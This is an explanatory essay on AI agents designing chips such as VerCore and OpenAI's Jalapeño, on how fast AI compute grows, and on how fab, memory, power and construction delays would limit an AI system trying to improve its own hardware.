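Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, describe an AI agent from their company, Verkor, that designed a small processor with very little help. Given a 219-word list of requirements, the agent worked for 12 hours, designed several versions of the processor, called VerCore, and produced the layout files that a factory would need. The requirements included a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, and the best version reached 1.48 GHz in timing calculations. The team estimates that it would be about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011.

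The agent found its own mistakes by comparing VerCore with Spike, an existing simulator that shows what a processor of this type should do at each step. In one test, the third value that VerCore stored was wrong. The agent found that VerCore had already started on the instruction after a jump, which it should have skipped, and failed to cancel it. The agent then fixed the circuit and ran the test again.

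The company measured the results itself and reports a simulated design. VerCore uses ASAP7, a research design kit that imitates a modern manufacturing process but isn't tied to any factory. To manufacture the processor, someone would have to redo the layout for a real process.

VerCore is also tiny, covering about 2,800 square micrometres without its caches. About 300,000 copies would fit on the largest chip that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. More than half of the money often goes to checking the design, because a single manufacturing attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars.

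*QiMeng* (2025) lists guaranteed correctness among the main obstacles to fully automatic processor design. Its example is Intel's Pentium 4, which needed an accuracy of 99.9999999999% in functional checks. Running more tests on a faster computer helps only to a limited extent, because a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 585 years. Designers therefore combine selected tests with mathematical proofs. Spike exists only because people had already defined and simulated the instructions that VerCore carries out. An agent that invented a new kind of computer would have to produce its own standard of correctness.

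Some processors designed by AI agents have run on FPGAs, which are chips whose connections users can change after manufacture. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes two simple processors that an agent designed with guidance from engineers, especially during debugging. Mohammed loaded the first onto an FPGA and took the second as far as a description in logic gates. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) also uses FPGAs to evaluate agent-designed processors. A circuit that works on an FPGA works physically, but it usually runs more slowly than it would on a dedicated chip.

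Researchers are moving on to harder designs. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) is about improving an out-of-order core, a processor that rearranges instructions to avoid waiting. *CHIA* (2026) cites a second paper from Verkor. According to that paper's title, an agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

### A later model on a chip that earlier models helped design

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the clearest case of a manufactured chip that AI helped design and that also runs AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, a chip company, and said that its own models had sped up parts of the design and optimisation. Laboratory samples were already running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, one of OpenAI's language models.

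This model was probably newer than the ones that helped design the chip. Peddie reports in *OpenAI's Jalapeño* that OpenAI sent the finished design to manufacturing in November 2025, and the GPT-5.3-Codex models came out in 2026. Google may have an older example, because it trains Gemini on TPUs and AlphaChip laid out parts of several TPUs. But AlphaChip is not an earlier version of Gemini, so one AI system helped to build hardware for another.

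OpenAI has released few details about what its models contributed. It says AI helped optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits, which made room for more computing power. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, described "massive area reductions" on a podcast, in components that people had already optimised. He said human designers would have needed weeks to find such changes.

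If AI made the arithmetic circuits 10% smaller, the same area would hold about 11% more of them. By the roofline calculation, this would speed up only tasks limited by arithmetic speed, and text generation by language models is often limited by how fast data arrives from memory. A gain of a few per cent in the chip's useful speed therefore seems plausible, but OpenAI has not published the circuit sizes, so the true figure could be quite different.

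The time saved is equally uncertain. OpenAI counts nine months from the initial design to the start of manufacturing, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this type. Peddie counts about 16 months, starting from a blank sheet in mid-2024. They may be counting from different stages. If AI saved one month, it shortened OpenAI's stage from ten months to nine, or by a tenth. The whole project, from mid-2024 to the first deployment planned for the end of 2026, would take about 30 months, and one month is about 3% of that.

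The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis has checked some of this by running its own benchmark on Jalapeño with OpenAI's engineers in their laboratory. It accepts that AI sped up the design, but also credits a strong team, sensible design decisions and a lot of money. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, points out how little the companies disclosed. Chen and colleagues note more generally in their survey that outsiders learn about self-improvement inside the leading companies only from what those companies publish.

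People and other companies did most of the work. According to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, OpenAI's engineers designed the chip with Broadcom, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. SK Hynix and Samsung supply Broadcom with memory chips, and Celestica builds the servers. Even if AI had designed the chip instantly, more than a year would still have passed between the end of design and the planned deployment.

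Jalapeño is also a chip for running models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design it for training new ones and still depends heavily on NVIDIA. The chip could contribute to the next model indirectly, by running AI agents that do research or by taking over ChatGPT's traffic to free other chips for training.

Once the Jalapeño chip existed, AI also wrote code for it. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, and OpenAI used its coding agent Codex with a newer model, GPT-Astra, to port three more models to the chip. Each new chip therefore changes the limit on what better code can achieve, and the AI system can start optimising code again.

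Jalapeño shows that AI can contribute to a chip that runs a later AI, but one round is not enough to tell whether the process can sustain itself, because the next gain could be larger or smaller. OpenAI could test this by giving the same model the same circuit to improve, for the same number of days, once on the old chips and once on Jalapeño. Any additional savings the model found on Jalapeño would measure how much the new chip helps to design its successor. OpenAI plans several generations of the chip, so it could repeat the comparison with each one to see whether the advantage grows.

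## How fast the chip industry adds computing power

The industry that produced Jalapeño was adding computing power quickly long before AI helped it design chips. A result that assumes fixed hardware can still describe a real system well if the system improves much faster than new machines arrive. The system would have to improve quickly, because the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has recently doubled every nine months, which is a rise of 10% about every five weeks.

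### Better chips and more chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.) covers 57 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with the number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both growing by a factor of 1.6. Power use doubled each year. Each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, therefore used about 25% more electricity every year, so some of the gain in performance per chip came from using more power.

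Newer AI chips also gain speed mainly by doing more calculations at the same time. A program that has to run its steps one after another would have sped up by much less than a factor of 2.5 per year.

Most of the later figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures computing power in H100 equivalents. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as NVIDIA's H100 counts as 2.3. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and stood at 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical capacity doubles every ten months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Its electrical capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts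 over the same period. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that a dollar spent on these chips buys 49% more performance each year.

In each row below, the last two columns multiply to give the total.

| Measured | Total growth per year | From more hardware | From better hardware |
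|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times the chips | 1.6 times the performance per chip |
| Largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times the power | 1.4 times the performance per watt |
| OpenAI, 2023–2025 | 4.1 times | 3.1 times the power | 1.3 times the performance per watt |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times the spending | 1.5 times the performance per dollar |

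Recent growth in computing power has come more from money and electricity than from better chips. An AI system that designed better chips would therefore speed up the smaller source of growth.

The world's stock of AI chips grew faster than 2.5 times a year for a while. It roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, so the existing stock was small compared with each new quarter's sales. This effect is wearing off, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the latest year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

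The growth rate also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that over that same year, capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times. The counts are estimates, and most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an uncertainty range of roughly a factor of two.

### Six months and three years

Suppose an AI system spends six months improving its own software. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the leading computers become about 1.6 times (√2.5) as powerful in that time, and about 16 times (2.5³) as powerful over three years.

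The effect on a theorem or model depends on how it uses compute. The last two rows of this table use the median values from Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion. They compare the speed of software progress with what it would be at the same software level on the original hardware.

| Result | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Search that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps | n rises by less than 1 | n rises by 4 |
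| Search that takes n² steps | n rises by 26% | n rises fourfold |
| Software progress, if labour can partly replace compute | 15% faster | 2.3 times as fast |
| Software progress, if compute alone limits research | 32% faster | 5.2 times as fast |

For exponential searches, hardware can be treated as fixed even over three years. In the growth models, fixed hardware is a fair approximation over six months, though less so if compute alone limits research. Over three years, it is a poor approximation. A company that kept up OpenAI's recent pace would double its compute in six months and increase it 70-fold in three years, so the approximation would fail sooner for that company.

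Very large gains still take a long time. Supercomputer performance, growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, takes seven and a half years to increase a thousandfold. The performance of a single chip, growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, takes almost 15.

### One company's compute and the world's

A company can rent existing machines much sooner than the industry can make new ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns much of the hardware it uses. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic had about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, so this one contract added about a quarter to its computing power without changing the world's total.

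A company can sometimes increase its research compute without signing a contract. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. If OpenAI stopped serving users, it could immediately double its research compute using the machines it already had. A growth model that holds research compute fixed could therefore be wrong by a factor of two after one management decision.

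However, a company can't rent more compute than the world has. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so renting every AI chip in the world would have raised its compute only seven- to tenfold. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. They reach about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow hardly any faster than the total. Competition for machines has already raised prices, with an hour on an AI chip becoming about 30% more expensive in 2026.

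A self-improving program that could pay for computing would be in the same position. It might multiply its resources several times within weeks if owners would rent to it, but it could not get a thousand times the world's present stock of computing hardware until someone built that much.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

Once engineers have designed a chip, mask makers produce plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A factory uses the plates to print the layers on silicon wafers. Packaging then joins the finished processors to their memory. After testing, the processors go into a data centre that has enough electricity to run them.

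The durations below come from IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, Epoch AI (including its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) and the construction-software company Archdesk. The duration for new factories comes from a statement by TSMC's chief executive, quoted by SemiWiki. The row on first samples uses the dates of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which went to manufacturing in November 2025 and was running in the laboratory by June 2026.

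| Stage | Duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an advanced AI chip | A year or more | Thinking and checking |
| Processing a wafer with 100 layers | 80 to 150 days | Physical processing and waiting for machines |
| Masks, wafers, packaging and first tests together | At most about 7 months | Mostly physical processing |
| Installing delivered chips | 3 months in early 2025, weeks by the end of the year | Physical work and testing |
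| Building a data centre up to 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Construction and power supply |
| Connecting a 50-megawatt data centre to the grid | About 8 years in London, 10 in Amsterdam | Waiting for capacity, studies and construction |
| Building a chip factory | 2 to 3 years, then 1 to 2 to raise output | Construction, then finding and fixing faults |

These figures vary in reliability. The wafer estimate multiplies 0.8 to 1.5 days per layer by 100 layers, the number Semiconductor Engineering expected for 5-nanometre chips before factories were making 7-nanometre ones. Extreme ultraviolet lithography has since reduced the number of separate patterning steps, so the time may be shorter. The one-year figure for the Colossus 2 data centre is xAI's own projection. Epoch AI normally assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The grid figures are the least reliable,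 because Archdesk took them from another company's account of research by the property firm JLL.

The stages also overlap, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total time. Companies start building data centres years before they have the chips to fill them, and factories years before they have the designs to manufacture.

Most of the chips that enter service during a six-month software loop were therefore already on order or in production when the loop began. They add to the system's compute, but the system's improvements did not cause them to be made. In a growth model, compute then rises for outside reasons and not as part of a feedback loop. In three years, an AI system could help design a chip and then run on it, but a factory started at the beginning of that period would have only just opened.

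### Memory, factories and electricity

Shortages of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor), rather than of processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Factory capacity was short in 2026 as well. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC was adding 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, with volume production due between the first half of 2027 and 2028, and that supply would probably stay tight for three years. TSMC was also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which avoids waiting for a new building but leaves less capacity for 5-nanometre chips. The company said, in remarks copied to a SemiWiki forum, that it now plans capacity with customers at least two to three years ahead.

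Electricity is a separate constraint. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that a typical solar, wind or battery project takes five years and a transmission line about ten, and that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data-centre connections. Some companies build their own gas power plants instead. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* lists OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Hyperion among the projects that rely on gas turbines, partly because gas plants are fairly quick to build. But the waiting list for turbines stretches into the early 2030s, so gas is a quick option only for companies already on the list.

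About 16 gigawatts of data-centre capacity were due for completion in 2026, but only about 5 were under construction when analysts at Sightline Climate counted, according to Archdesk. So announced capacity is a poor guide to how much compute will exist a year later.

### Could AI and robots shorten the delays?

All these delays come from projects that people designed, managed and built, so they can't show how long the same work would take with capable AI systems and robots.

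Some evidence suggests that the delays could shrink a lot. The slowest gigawatt data centre takes more than three times as long to build as the fastest, and physics doesn't explain the difference. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks within a year. Meta put some of its chips in tents to avoid waiting for ordinary buildings. If human managers can save this much time, AI planners might save more, and robots could work through the night. Connecting to the grid also involves permits and studies. These are largely paperwork, but governments and utilities would have to agree to handle them faster.

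Chip factories are harder to speed up. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* describes them as essentially the most complex factories people build, with hundreds or thousands of specialised machines and thousands of process steps. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said there were "no shortcuts" to building a chip factory. Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that chips had come to take much longer to make, despite better factories and tools, because the chips had become more complicated. AI-designed chips could continue that trend if they needed more layers.

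Raising a new factory's output depends partly on thinking, because engineers have to work out why chips fail. But to test a correction fully, they have to send wafers through the whole process, which takes 80 to 150 days. Only two to nine such tests fit one after another into the one or two years that Wei gave. Better engineers could test several corrections at once and choose them more carefully, but they would still have to wait for the wafers to finish.

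The same wait limits how often an AI system could redesign its own chip. If it finished each design instantly, waited seven months for working samples, as with Jalapeño, and studied them before designing the next chip, it could complete five rounds in three years. Using one of the fastest factories instead of an average one would save about six weeks per round, enough for a sixth round. Manufacturing would take up almost all of the time between generations. Each round would produce only a few samples, and making enough chips to fill a data centre would take longer.
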